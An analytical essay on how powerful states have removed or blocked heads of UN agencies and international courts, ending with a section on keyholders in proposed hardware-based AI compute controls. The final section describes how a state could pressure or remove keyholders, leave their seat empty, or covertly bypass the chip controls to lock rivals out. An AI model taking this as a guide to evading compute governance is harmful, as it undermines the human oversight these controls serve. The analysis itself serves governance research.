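The agency became tougher on Iran that autumn, but Iran's own actions explain this better than a deal does. In August Iran resumed uranium conversion, an early stage in making nuclear fuel, and many governments on the Board condemned it. Britain, France and Germany then decided it was time to report Iran to the Security Council, and the United States supported them. On 24 September the Board adopted a resolution under which Iran could be referred if it did not comply, as VOA reported. ElBaradei had said all along that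 the decision to refer Iran belonged to member states. In ElBaradei (2005), *Press Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei on Iran*, he told Iran that the international community was dissatisfied with its cooperation, and said he looked forward to working with Iran on the remaining questions.

Public statements cannot show what ElBaradei may have told governments in private. His relations with Washington improved. In May 2006 Rice thanked him for his stewardship and said he had been "very supportive" of an American agreement on civilian nuclear trade with India, which had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (State Department's *Joint Press Conference with Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice* (2006)). He sided with the United States on that contested question, but this was almost a year after the vote and had nothing to do with Iran.

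## How common are such cases, and what decides how they end?

The United States opposed Boutros-Ghali, Bustani and ElBaradei, and newspapers followed all three contests. These cases could be a misleading sample, because the Soviet Union and China have also campaigned against Secretaries-General, and some contests took place in organizations that attract much less attention than the UN.

### Soviet campaigns against Lie and Hammarskjöld

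On 12 October 1950 the Security Council voted on another term for Trygve Lie as UN Secretary-General. Nine members voted in favour, Nationalist China abstained and the Soviet Union voted against. The American ambassador, Warren Austin, who supported Lie, was in the chair and announced that the Soviet veto had defeated him. According to the US State Department's *Extract From Daily Secret Summary No. 75* (1950), a telegram from the American mission, the Soviet ambassador accused Lie of trying to turn the UN into a tool of the US-led group. He repeated another delegate's remark that when Lie was in America he was "an Assistant Secretary of State of the US". Lie had strongly supported the UN's intervention in Korea that summer.

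The Soviet Union then offered to vote for almost anyone else, and nominated a Mexican, a Lebanese and an Indian. The United States would not accept any replacement. When the Mexican, Luis Padilla Nervo, seemed close to a majority, the United States threatened to use its veto for the first time, and he withdrew. The Council told the General Assembly that it could not agree.

The British ambassador had already suggested on 12 October that the Council could leave the matter to the Assembly. On 1 November, the UN General Assembly extended Lie's term in *Continuation in office of the Secretary-General of the United Nations* (1950). Only the Soviet Union and its allies voted against. Australia abstained because it considered the vote illegal, and in 1966 Francis Plimpton, a former American deputy ambassador to the UN, said it had "little taint of legality".

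The Assembly has never repeated this. Global Observatory's *Vetoes, Zombie Candidates, and the Lowest Common Denominator* (2016) calls it a "political coup almost unthinkable today". The move was possible because the United States wanted Lie to stay and could count on a large majority in an Assembly of 60 members.

The Soviet Union got much of what it wanted anyway, because Lie resigned in 1952. The Security Council then considered eight candidates, according to *In Hindsight* (2016) by Security Council Report, a research group that follows the Council. The first four were vetoed or got too few votes, and the Soviet Union would accept only one of the next four, Dag Hammarskjöld of Sweden.

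In September 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev turned against Hammarskjöld over the UN's military operation in the Congo. He proposed replacing the Secretary-General with a committee of three, one each from the Western, communist and neutral countries, who would all have had to agree before the UN could act. On 3 October he told Hammarskjöld to resign. Hammarskjöld answered that he would stay, and most of the Assembly applauded him. The Soviet Union later stopped recognizing him and refused to pay its share of the Congo operation.

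The Soviet campaign against Hammarskjöld failed while he was alive. The Charter had no procedure for removing him, and the Soviet Union had few votes outside its own bloc. Days before Khrushchev's speech, the Assembly had backed the Congo operation by 70 to 0, with 11 abstentions. Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961, a year and a half before his term ended. If he had wanted a third term, the Soviet Union could have vetoed it.

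### China and Kurt Waldheim

China vetoed Kurt Waldheim of Austria twice in 1971 and then abstained, which let him win. In 1976, when he sought a second term, China vetoed him once and then voted for him.

When Waldheim ran for a third term in 1981, Britain endorsed him and the United States, the Soviet Union and France supported him unofficially. China kept vetoing him, although he received at least nine votes in every round and many diplomats had assumed it would give way again. His aides later complained that the Chinese had led them to expect only a symbolic veto. Waldheim gave up in early December.

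China kept out a candidate whom every other permanent member would have accepted, but the United States blocked China's own preferred candidate, Salim Ahmed Salim. China was paying less than 2% of the UN's budget at the time.

### Contests outside the UN's top job

Robert Watson lost his post in an ordinary election. He had chaired the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, since 1997. In February 2001 the oil company ExxonMobil sent the White House a memo asking whether the United States could have him replaced. In April 2002 the Bush administration supported Rajendra Pachauri of India, who beat Watson by 76 votes to 49. The vote took place in Geneva two days before the special session on Bustani opened in The Hague.

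The memo does not prove that the White House acted on ExxonMobil's request. Developing countries also had their own reason to vote for Pachauri, who would become the panel's first chair from a developing country. American support probably helped him, but he might have won without it.

A more direct challenge came in 2023 at the International Organization for Migration (IOM), the UN's migration agency. António Vitorino of Portugal wanted a second term as Director General, and the United States backed his American deputy, Amy Pope, against him. European Union governments supported Vitorino. Pope led the first round by 98 votes to 67, short of the 110 she needed for a two-thirds majority, but Vitorino withdrew rather than go to another round.

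Any one government can block appointments and renewals to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which hears appeals in trade disputes, because they require consensus. The body had seven members with four-year terms, renewable once. In May 2016 the United States refused a second term to Seung Wha Chang of South Korea and criticized rulings in which he had taken part. From 2017 it blocked all new appointments. By December 2019 the Appellate Body had fewer than the three members it needed to hear a case, and the last one left in November 2020.

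These seven were judges rather than agency heads, but the case is important because the United States made the office itself stop working. About 130 WTO members have repeatedly asked to start filling the seats. Some trade lawyers argued that members could fill them by majority vote, but they never tried. The European Union and a group of other members set up their own appeals arrangement, which the United States did not join.

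The United States has been less successful with the WTO's Director-General. In October 2020 the Trump administration refused to join the consensus for Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala of Nigeria and supported her South Korean rival. The post stayed empty until the Biden administration dropped the objection in February 2021. In November 2024, weeks after Donald Trump won a second election, WTO members reappointed her, nine months before her first term ended. She was the only candidate, and many observers thought members had hurried to reappoint her before Trump returned to office. Her second term began in September 2025. Early reappointment can therefore keep a hostile government from blocking an official's second term, although it did not protect Bustani, who was reappointed early in 2000 and removed two years later.

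### The race to succeed Guterres in 2026

António Guterres's second term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026. The Security Council held its first straw poll on his successor on 30 July, and by early December it had held ten without agreeing on anyone.

The sixth poll, on 16 October, was the first in which the permanent members used coloured ballots, which showed how they had voted as a group. Each of the seven candidates received at least one "discourage" vote from a permanent member, according to Africanews' *All seven candidates to lead UN receive Security Council veto* (2026), which also said American media had reported that Washington opposed all seven. The poll is consistent with those reports but cannot confirm them, because the ballots were secret. American officials were more cautious. They told the Associated Press that none of the candidates was ideal but did not rule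 out supporting one, according to Boston 25 News' *Latest vote shows no candidate for UN chief has the required support*.

One of the seven, Olara Otunnu of Uganda, had been president of the Council in December 1981 and devised the straw polls that ended the deadlock over Waldheim. Ten members voted to discourage Otunnu.

The table shows the four leading candidates in the tenth poll, on 30 November, according to the Associated Press report *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (ABC News, 2026).

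| Candidate | Votes to encourage, of 15 | Permanent members opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 3 |

Grossi won a second term in 2023 as head of the IAEA, where no state has a veto, and he still holds that post. Three permanent members of the Security Council opposed him for the job in New York, one more than in October. The two jobs differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but his prospects depended heavily on whether a few governments could veto him.

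Governments sometimes bargain by objecting in straw polls, where an objection is not a formal veto. The United Arab Emirates nominated Nusseibeh only in October. Three permanent members opposed her on 20 November, but only one did ten days later. A diplomat thought the remaining objector was probably Britain, according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*.

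The Charter has no rule for what happens if the Council fails to agree, as Massoud points out in *What happens if the UN cannot agree on Antonio Guterres's successor?* (2026). Officials are considering an acting chief or an extension of Guterres's term, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026). If Sievers and Daws are right that the Assembly can no longer extend a term on its own, as it did for Lie, an extension would need the agreement of the five governments that cannot agree on a successor.

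### Ten contests compared

The table lists only contests over officials already in office, so it leaves out the 2026 race and Okonjo-Iweala's first appointment. Budget shares are approximate. The climate panel and the IOM depend largely on voluntary contributions, and the United States was the largest donor to both.

| Official and year | Majority required | Objector and its budget share | Rival candidate | What other states did | Result |
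|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie, UN, 1950 | 7 of 11 in the Council and no veto | Soviet Union, 6% | Several | Went round the veto in the Assembly | Stayed; resigned in 1952 |
| Hammarskjöld, UN, 1960 | No rule on removal | Soviet Union, 14% | None | Supported him, outside the Soviet bloc | Stayed until his death |
| Waldheim, UN, 1976 | 9 of 15 and no veto | China, 5.5% | One, with 3 votes | Supported him | Reappointed |
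| Waldheim, UN, 1981 | 9 of 15 and no veto | China, under 2% | Salim | Split between the two men | Blocked |
| Boutros-Ghali, UN, 1996 | 9 of 15 and no veto | United States, 25% | None until he stood aside | All 14 supported him | Blocked |
| Bustani, OPCW, 2002 | Two-thirds of those present and voting | United States, 22% | None | 47 voted with it, 43 abstained | Removed |
| Watson, climate panel, 2002 | Simple majority | United States, largest donor | Pachauri | Most voted for Pachauri | Defeated |
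| ElBaradei, IAEA, 2005 | Two-thirds of those present and voting | United States, 25% | None | None joined it | Reappointed |
| Chang, WTO, 2016 | Consensus | United States, 11% | None | None joined it | Blocked |
| Vitorino, IOM, 2023 | Two-thirds of those present and voting | United States, largest donor | Pope | Most voted for Pope | Withdrew |

Six of the ten officials lost their posts.

Officials lost in three of the five cases where one state could block them alone under the normal procedure (Lie, Waldheim twice, Boutros-Ghali and Chang), and in three of the five where the objector needed other countries' votes. The rates probably match because of which fights governments choose to start. A state that needs a majority and expects to fall short will often not force a vote, so the contests on record include more of the ones it could win.

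The rule does decide how much help the objector needs. Against Boutros-Ghali the United States needed none.

Money looks like a better explanation, but these cases cannot separate the effect of American dues from the effect of everything else the United States could offer or threaten. It was the largest contributor and also the most powerful country in the world, with many close allies. It won five of its six contests, while the Soviet Union and China, which paid much less, won one of four. There is evidence of a financial threat only in the cases of Boutros-Ghali and Bustani. China's success in 1981 shows that a small contributor with a veto can win, and the United States lost in 2005 while paying a quarter of the IAEA's budget. The Soviet refusal to pay for the Congo operation did not force Hammarskjöld out either.

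Three of the five officials who had a rival candidate lost, and so did three of the five who had none. A rival seems to matter mainly in open elections, where governments have to vote for somebody. Pachauri and Pope gave states that were not hostile to the incumbent a reason to vote for a change. By contrast, Boutros-Ghali was vetoed before any rival emerged, and the OPCW dismissed Bustani three months before it had a successor.

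The attitude of other states fits the results best. When the objector needed votes, it won if enough other governments supported it or abstained, as with Bustani, Watson and Vitorino. It lost if they refused, as with Hammarskjöld and ElBaradei. This is partly true by definition, since those governments' votes decided the result. The explanation is useful only if something known before the vote predicts what they will do.

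Governments seem more willing to resist a powerful state when they need the particular official for something and would soon notice the loss. Britain, France and Germany needed ElBaradei's inspectors for their negotiations with Iran, and many newly independent countries saw Hammarskjöld's UN as a protection against both superpowers. Bustani's supporters had less at stake, and many governments could believe that the OPCW was in trouble whoever was to blame.

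Allies also behaved differently when a single state had the power to block. Fourteen Council members voted for Boutros-Ghali, and no other WTO member joined the American objection to Chang, but the majority did not try to override the objector in either case. The only override was in 1950, when the United States organized one against the Soviet Union. A keyholder who relied on sympathetic governments would therefore need to know whether those governments would take a legal and financial risk to keep them in post, as well as vote for them.

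### How often does it happen?

How often agency heads seek another term and fail gives a rough base rate. At the UN, nine Secretaries-General have sought a second term, and Waldheim also sought a third. Permanent members vetoed the incumbent in four of these ten attempts (Lie in 1950, Waldheim in 1976 and 1981, and Boutros-Ghali in 1996), and the incumbent lost in two.

The IAEA has never refused another term to any of its five Directors General since 1961, and it has reappointed them twelve times in total. At the OPCW, all four heads who served before the summer of 2026 received a second term, although Bustani did not finish his.

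| Organization | Further terms sought | Refused | Removed mid-term |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| IAEA, since 1961 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| OPCW | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 26 | 2 | 1 |

Agency heads who want to stay on usually can. Both refusals happened at the UN, the only one of the three organizations where a single state has a veto, and the only dismissal happened at the OPCW. This comparison is better evidence for the effect of a veto than the ten contests, because it also counts the years when nobody objected. The evidence is still limited, because the IAEA would also have had a refusal if ElBaradei's opponents had found twelve votes in 2005.

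These rates are also poor estimates of the risk to a keyholder who has just refused to sign something that a great power wants. The 8% rate of refusal is too low, because most of the 26 attempts met no serious opposition. Six of the ten officials in the comparison lost, but that 60% rate may be too high, because the table would omit objections that a government raised quietly and then dropped, or too low, because it would also omit officials who left without a public fight.

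With only ten cases, one judgement can also change the pattern. If Lie's resignation under the Soviet boycott counts as a Soviet win, the states that could block alone won four of their five cases instead of three. Six of the ten cases involve the same country, and the cases span more than seventy years, during which UN membership grew from 60 to 193.

Even the record of formal vetoes is uncertain, because the Council votes in private. Global Observatory counts 27 vetoes over Secretary-General appointments by 1971. Security Council Report has published a list with 38 in 1971 alone, 14 against Waldheim and 12 against each of two other candidates. The two counts conflict, and the list may be wrong, since in the group's own later account China vetoed Waldheim only twice that year.

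### Exits that leave no record

Quiet resignations are a bigger gap in the record. If Brazil had agreed to call Bustani home in January 2002, there would have been no vote or judgment, and the change would have looked like an ordinary diplomatic posting. If Boutros-Ghali had taken the extra year the Americans offered, he would appear in the record as a Secretary-General who stayed slightly longer than he promised.

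Some officials must have accepted offers like these, but it is impossible to say how many. An official who leaves quietly usually has a reason to say nothing, such as a new job, a pension or a reputation to protect, and the government that wanted the change has no reason to announce it. Others may not seek another term because someone told them privately that they would not get it. Their terms end on schedule, and they appear in the base rate as people who did not want to continue.

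The known cases therefore mostly involve officials who refused to leave. An official who was less confident or had more to lose at home might have left after the first private conversation.

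## Do officials who can be replaced change how they act?

Agency heads who can foresee which decisions would turn a powerful state against them may avoid those decisions to keep their jobs. The state then has no reason to campaign against anyone, and if the threat worked perfectly there would be no dismissals. This kind of influence may leave no sign, whereas even a quiet resignation puts a new person in the post.

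The UN, the IAEA and the OPCW refused two of 26 requests for a further term and dismissed one head mid-term. Such outcomes may be rare because most heads face little risk, or because most avoid actions that would put them at risk. The cases of Boutros-Ghali, Bustani and ElBaradei do not settle the question, because the threat of losing their posts did not deter them.

An official may do what a government wants out of fear, or because the government picked someone who already agreed with it. The difference matters because secure tenure can remove fear but does not change anyone's opinions. To separate the two, a researcher needs many similar decisions by the same people, made both when they could lose their posts and when they could not. Agency heads leave no such record, but international judges do, because they decide many cases and some courts publish their votes.

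### Choosing judges who already agree

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against European governments and has one judge for each member state. In *The Politics of International Judicial Appointments*, Voeten used a new collection of the judges' dissents to estimate their positions relative to one another. The main division was between activist and restrained judges. Neither the judges' legal traditions nor their countries' human rights records explained this division, but the judges' positions were linked to the governments that had appointed them.

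This fits the idea that governments choose judges who share their views better than the idea that judges fear losing their posts. It does not rule out fear, because judges could still seek another term at the time of the study. A judge who ruled with restraint may have believed in restraint, or may have wanted to please a government that did.

In *Agents, Trustees, and International Courts*, Elsig and Pollack found that governments also screened candidates for the WTO's Appellate Body rigorously, paying close attention to candidates' views on the issues those governments cared about. They called the process "deeply politicized", as quoted in *The Politicization of the Appellate Body Nomination Process* (2011). Governments that screen candidates well have less need to threaten them once they are in office.

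A 2005 study by Posner and de Figueiredo, cited in Hermansen and Naurin's *Shaping the Bench* (2023), found that judges on the International Court of Justice also tend to follow the preferences of the states that appoint them.

### What changed when Strasbourg judges could no longer be reappointed

Until 2010, judges on the European Court of Human Rights served six-year terms and needed their own government to nominate them again if they wanted another. They also had to sit in cases against that government, so a judge who wanted to stay had to rule on the conduct of the people who controlled the renomination.

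In 2010 a reform replaced these terms with a single nine-year term. It applied at once to the judges already on the court, who no longer had a reappointment to lose. If the governments' choice of judges were the whole explanation, these judges' rulings on their own countries should have stayed much the same.

Øyvind Stiansen compared judges' votes before and after the reform of reappointment rules and found that their tendency to favour their own state fell significantly. Hermansen and Naurin take this as evidence that some of the earlier favouritism was strategic. Stiansen's finding is the best evidence in this literature that the prospect of reappointment changes behaviour, because the reform changed the incentive without changing the judges.

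Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, studied the same reform by analysing the arguments in judges' separate opinions as well as their votes. They argued that votes alone are a poor measure because there is often no outcome that proves a judge independent. After the reform, judges wrote more opinions, and more of these criticized the judge's own state while fewer defended it. Judges were also more likely to treat a violation as part of a systemic problem and to advise their governments on how to fix it.

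The increase in opinions may have another cause. The 2010 reform also let single judges reject hopeless applications and small committees decide repetitive ones, which probably left the larger panels with more contested cases. That could explain why judges wrote more opinions, but it does not easily explain why they became more critical of their own governments in particular.

*Holding Judges to Account*, by Hermansen and Naurin, cites studies of American state supreme courts, almost all of which have renewable terms. These studies also indicate that judges who need reappointment move towards the goals of whoever decides on it. Among international courts, 17 of the 24 active in 2014 let judges seek another term.

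Officials who cannot be reappointed can still face pressure. In an early version of *Institutional Reform and Judicial Behaviour in the European Court of Human Rights*, Stiansen pointed out that governments can reward loyal judges with other prestigious posts. He still found a change when reappointment ended, which suggests that those rewards did not fully replace it. Molbæk-Steensig later noted that a government may also pressure its judge over cases against other countries, which studies of home-state cases would miss.

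Governments can also put pressure on the court as a whole. PoliSciData summarizes a study of Strasbourg rulings up to 2019. The study compared established democracies that had criticized the court at reform conferences with similar states that had not, and found that the court went on to find fewer violations by the critics. The judges served single terms, so they were not protecting their own reappointment. They may have been protecting the court, but some governments had also begun to appoint more deferential judges. This evidence is weaker than Stiansen's because it comes from a second-hand summary that gives no figures.

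### Independence, accountability and transparency

Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argued in *The Judicial Trilemma* (2017) that an international court cannot fully have independence, accountability and transparency at the same time. Accountability here mainly means that judges must face reappointment, and transparency means that outsiders can see how each judge voted. Governments that can see the votes and decide who stays can punish a judge for a vote. Keeping judges independent therefore requires either hiding their individual votes or ending reappointment.

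| Court | Term | Individual votes | What the court gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg, before 2010 | Six years, renewable | Public | Independence |
| Strasbourg, since 2010 | Nine years, not renewable | Public | Accountability |
| Court of Justice of the European Union | Six years, renewable | Secret | Transparency |

Hermansen and Naurin tested how well secrecy works at the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, and the lower court attached to it. Governments kept their judge on 73% of the 248 occasions between 1952 and 2020 when they could have kept or replaced one. The researchers then used party manifestos to measure how much the government deciding on renewal differed on economic questions from the one that first appointed the judge.

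A change from a conservative to a social democratic prime minister, or the reverse, more than doubled the odds that a judge would be replaced, which would raise a 27% risk to over 40%. As a check, the same comparison was made for judges of the higher court who resigned mid-term, where governments had no decision to make, and it showed no such pattern.

Secret votes do not secure a judge's job, although they may still protect a judge's independence. A government that cannot see how a judge voted has to guess, and an easy way to guess is to look at who appointed the judge. The judge gains little by ruling in the government's favour, since the government will not know. Hermansen and Naurin repeat in a revised version, *Shaping the Bench* (2025), that their findings challenge the belief that renewable terms weaken independence.

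They argue that most judges keep their seats because an experienced judge with influence is useful even to a government that disagrees with that judge. Judges whose colleagues had elected them to leading positions had about half the odds of being replaced, though the estimate is imprecise enough that there may be no effect. Similarly, Britain, France and Germany wanted to keep ElBaradei because they needed his inspectors in Iran. Judges who rely on this protection depend on the president and colleagues who hand out the important work.

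A joint ruling can conceal how each judge voted, but an agency head's decisions, such as signing a report on Iran or offering inspectors for Iraq, are public. If Dunoff and Pollack are right, an agency head who can seek another term is in the position of a Strasbourg judge before 2010, whose votes were public and who could be reelected.

### The case for keeping officials replaceable

Principal-agent theory, which political scientists borrowed from economics, treats states as employers, or principals, and international officials as their agents. States delegate authority, with conditions, because they cannot do the work themselves. Officials have their own goals and often know more than the states do. On this account, states use the threat of replacement to make sure officials do the job they were hired for.

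Findlay gives examples of how much more an agency's staff can know than its member states. The organization that monitors the ban on nuclear tests collects so much data that most members choose not to receive all of it, and only its staff see everything. IAEA rules bar member states from seeing confidential inspection material, and few delegations have time to read the budget documents. IAEA staff have sometimes used a crisis to change inspection practices without specific Board approval, which members call "mission creep". A board that cannot follow the details may find it easier to control who runs the agency than what it does.

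The United States complained that Bustani had taken on roles nobody gave him, which is the kind of problem principal-agent theory describes. Someone who accepts that theory could describe his dismissal as the system working properly, regardless of how the ILO tribunal ruled on its legality.

That description leaves out who the principal is. An agency head works for all the members together, but the threat of replacement often comes from one of them. The United States vetoed a second term for Boutros-Ghali, whom the other fourteen Security Council members wanted to keep. Bustani's case is less clear because 48 states voted to remove him, though they made up only a third of the membership. The theory can justify control by the members collectively without justifying what happened in either case.

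Alter (2008), in *Agents or Trustees?*, doubted that the theory fits judges at all. She called judges trustees, whom states choose for their professional standing in order to get rulings that others will accept. She expected the threat of not being reappointed to matter less to them because they care about their reputation among lawyers. The Strasbourg evidence counts against a strong version of this claim, since judges changed their behaviour when the threat disappeared. Hermansen and Naurin suggest a compromise, in which governments want judges who share their views but also need them to be respected, because a judge with no standing among colleagues cannot influence a ruling.

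WTO members never agreed on which model applied to their own judges. Van Damme (2017) reports in *Application of the Judicial Trilemma to the WTO Dispute Settlement System* that a minority considered the Appellate Body an agent of the membership, without all the powers of an international court. The United States acted on a similar view when it refused Chang a second term. Hillman (2017) argued instead, in *Independence at the Top of the Triangle*, that independence should come first. She had served on the Appellate Body, which gives her both inside knowledge and a stake in the argument.

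Agency heads fit neither model well. Like trustees, they promise to take no instructions from governments, but the IAEA Statute puts the Director General under the Board's authority. Findlay describes a bargain in which the staff respect the members' rights and act impartially, and in return the members let them run their own operations.

An official who doesn't fear being replaced might ignore the members or stop working hard. The Strasbourg reform offers a little evidence against this, because judges who could not be reappointed wrote more opinions and gave governments more practical advice. But judges have a steady flow of cases to answer and colleagues who read their drafts. An agency head with a long agenda and an inattentive board could more easily neglect the members or the work.

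### The evidence on agency heads

Agency heads have no voting record to analyze. Findlay's study covers three weapons agencies, and he calls the number of cases "tiny". He is a former diplomat who knows these organizations well, and he bases his conclusions on his own judgement and on examples rather than data.

He concludes that an agency's staff cannot risk completely losing the confidence of a major power, especially one that pays much of the budget, and he cites Bustani's dismissal as proof. Short of that, he sees considerable room to act, because governments often want opposite things and their pressures can cancel out. Iraq accused Hans Blix, the IAEA's head, of being too hard on it, while the United States accused him of being too soft.

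Findlay's clearest example of reappointment affecting conduct is Yukiya Amano, who gave priority to cancer treatment and other peaceful uses of nuclear technology that developing countries wanted. Findlay thinks this was "presumably" meant partly to secure Amano's re-election and partly to win support for the agency's other work, including inspections. If this guess about motive is right, the need for votes made Amano attentive to many weaker states rather than one powerful one, as one would expect on a board without a veto.

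Timidity is harder to establish. Findlay notes that the IAEA has never fully used the inspection powers in its Statute. Its only special inspection was in Romania, at the government's invitation. North Korea refused its request for one, and Findlay thinks the refusal reinforced the agency's long-standing reluctance to try. Heads of the agency may have feared for their posts, but they may equally have seen no point in requesting inspections that a state would refuse.

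Governments can also take work away from an agency they do not trust. In 1991 the United States hesitated to let the IAEA verify the dismantling of Iraq's nuclear programme because it feared the agency's staff would not be vigorous enough. The compromise was to put the inspection team under the personal authority of Director General Hans Blix. An agency head who wants to keep the organization relevant therefore has a reason to satisfy a powerful member even when their own job is safe.

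### Did the successors behave differently?

If Bustani's successors at the OPCW learned from his dismissal, they should have been more careful with the United States. Rogelio Pfirter, his immediate successor, is the obvious person to examine, but caution is hard to observe because it mostly consists of not doing things. If Pfirter was careful, it may have been because of Bustani's dismissal, because he was a more cautious diplomat, or because he inherited a shrinking agency.

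The boldest decision after the dismissal came in 2014, when Director-General Ahmet Üzümcü set up the mission to investigate chemical attacks in Syria. He agreed it with the Syrian government, and the Executive Council endorsed it afterwards. The dismissal had therefore not made the office permanently passive, but the mission does not show that an OPCW head would defy the United States, which also wanted the attacks investigated.

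The contrast is sharper between two successive heads of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei and Yukiya Amano. In October 2009, after Amano's election, the American mission in Vienna reported that he had described himself as firmly on the American side on every key strategic decision, including senior appointments and Iran. The *Guardian* published the cable in 2010. In November 2011 Amano gave the Board a detailed account of Iran's suspected work on nuclear weapons. American officials had accused ElBaradei of holding back such detail.

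Amano did act differently, but fear is a poor explanation. He seems to have held these views before he took office, and the United States had wanted him to win. ElBaradei had just shown that an IAEA head could survive American opposition, so Amano had less reason to be afraid than Pfirter did. The agency also had more evidence on Iran in 2011 than in 2005, and ElBaradei might have published some of it too.

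ElBaradei's case comes closest to a before-and-after test, since he held the same post before and after the United States stopped opposing him. But Iran resumed uranium conversion soon afterwards, which could explain any change in his tone. Private papers showing that an agency head dropped a plan because of how a government would react would be much better evidence, but officials have little reason to write such a thing down.

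## How could a powerful state put pressure on the holder of an AI compute key?

A government that replaces a keyholder might get the signature it wants the next morning, while one that replaces an agency head may wait months for a friendlier report. How much a government would gain by replacing a keyholder depends on how AI chips check signatures and on what happens to a key when its holder leaves.

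### How a signature controls a chip

To sign a message digitally, a keyholder uses a private key that nobody else has, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature is genuine. Phones make this check before installing an update, so that only the manufacturer can change their software. An AI chip would store the public keys of several keyholders. It would not run a very large job, or accept new rules about what it may run, until enough of them had signed.

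The most detailed design comes from three 2025 reports on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" commissioned by ARIA, a British public research funder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that can read everything that goes in and out and can stop the chip. If somebody broke the seal, the device would erase its secret keys and could also blow microscopic fuses to disable the chip permanently.

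The second processor would also count signatures. Petrie and Aarne (2025) set out the procedure in code in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The processor ignores signatures from anyone not on a list of authorized signers and counts each signer only once. If enough keyholders have signed to reach the signature threshold, it accepts the new rules. Otherwise it keeps the old ones. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring a large majority to replace the whole set of rules and a smaller majority to adjust a number within an agreed range.

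Keyholders might sign updates, which change the rules on every chip, or licences, which allow a particular owner to use their chips or a particular training run to go ahead. Both would have to expire, because a chip's owner controls what reaches it and could block an order to stop. Petrie and colleagues therefore conclude that a permission that expires is the only reliable way to shut a chip off. Their example is an update that lasts three months.

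*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design that also relies on expiry. Thousands of small circuits spread across the chip would each control a simple but essential step in its calculations and block that step without recent authorization. Each circuit would generate a one-time number, the owner would send it to whoever grants permission, and the circuit would wait for a signed reply.

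The chips stop if the keyholder doesn't renew their permissions before they expire, whether because the holder objects to a run, is ill or has just lost the job.

### How far the proposals have got

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues described an early version of the idea, which Ansari (2026) summarizes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*: a training run would start only once every required party had signed for it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) suggests something similar and also proposes an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. The obvious precedent is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, under which nobody can launch one alone.

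In an April 2026 survey of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, Ansari placed shared control of training runs in the lowest of four categories, "speculative", and reported no prototype. The open questions Ansari listed included how to choose the signatories and what should happen when one of them does not respond. A state that wanted to influence a keyholder would focus on these two points.

Some of the parts needed for a compute key system already exist. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has secret keys fused into it at the factory and checks that its basic software carries a valid signature. But Nvidia designed these features to protect customers who share a data centre, and they do not stop an owner with a laboratory from attacking the chip itself.

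New hardware would also take years to spread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the necessary parts to all the leading chips, and that older chips would stay useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If a manufacturer began at the end of 2026, controlled chips would displace the others between the second half of 2030 and the end of 2034. Until then, a state could train a model on its older chips without anyone's permission.

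There is also no agreement that international officials should hold the keys. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect the signatories to be major states or groups of states. They considered giving each state several independent representatives who could vote differently, but thought governments would have an incentive to force them to vote together. A government can instruct its own representative and replace one who disobeys, and no board or tribunal would have a role in the decision.

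Officials are more likely to hold keys if an international body gives the approvals. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a strict variant in which chips would run only code that an international authority had certified, such as the code for using one particular model on one type of server. Someone at that authority would have to control its key, and that person would be in much the same position as the Director-General of the OPCW or the IAEA.

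### Who has the key the next day?

Dismissing an official does not cancel the official's key, because the chip stores a list of public keys and no information about who holds which office. In Petrie and Aarne's design, only another signed update can change the list. The embedded off-switches are more rigid, because according to Ansari their public keys are in the chip's permanent memory. A dismissed official who kept the private key could go on signing valid permissions until the other holders changed the list or, with the embedded off-switches, for as long as the chips lasted.

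An agency would probably avoid this by keeping the private key in a guarded device on its own premises and giving the holder access to it. Control of the key would then pass to whoever takes over the office.

When an agency head is removed, the compute key may pass to the deputy. Bustani's deputy, John Gee, ran the OPCW for about three months after the dismissal. If the Director-General had held a compute key, Gee would have had it the next day. Nothing suggests that he would have signed whatever Washington wanted, and his fellow Australians might have objected as much as Brazilians if he had. But a state planning a removal would want to know first how the deputy was likely to use the key. An acting head can sign too, so the state would not need a successor whom the whole membership could accept.

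Blocked reappointment is slower than removal but more predictable, since everybody knows when the term ends. Boutros-Ghali stayed in office for six weeks after the American veto. A keyholder in his position could have kept refusing to sign during that time, but the key would then have gone to a successor whom the objecting state had helped choose. That state might still not get the successor it wanted, because others would also be judging the candidates. Its veto would be better at keeping out people who were sure to refuse than at installing someone who was sure to sign.

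A state that used this route would have to put off its training run until the key holder's term ended. The delay might not harm it much. Belfield notes that companies plan these runs long in advance and that only a few can afford them, once or twice a year. If the state's rivals needed the same signatures, they would have to wait too.

A powerful state could block the appointment of a new key holder, leaving nobody in control of the key. The United States stopped the work of the WTO's Appellate Body in this way, by blocking every new appointment from 2017. If permissions expire unless the key holder renews them, an empty seat has the same effect as a refusal. This would normally not help a state that wants approval for its own run, but it might greatly help one that wants to stop somebody else's.

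The danger is greatest if one state has secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that this state could refuse to sign any more updates, which would lock down everyone else's chips while its own kept working. Blocking the appointment of a keyholder could have the same effect, and would look more like an ordinary personnel dispute.

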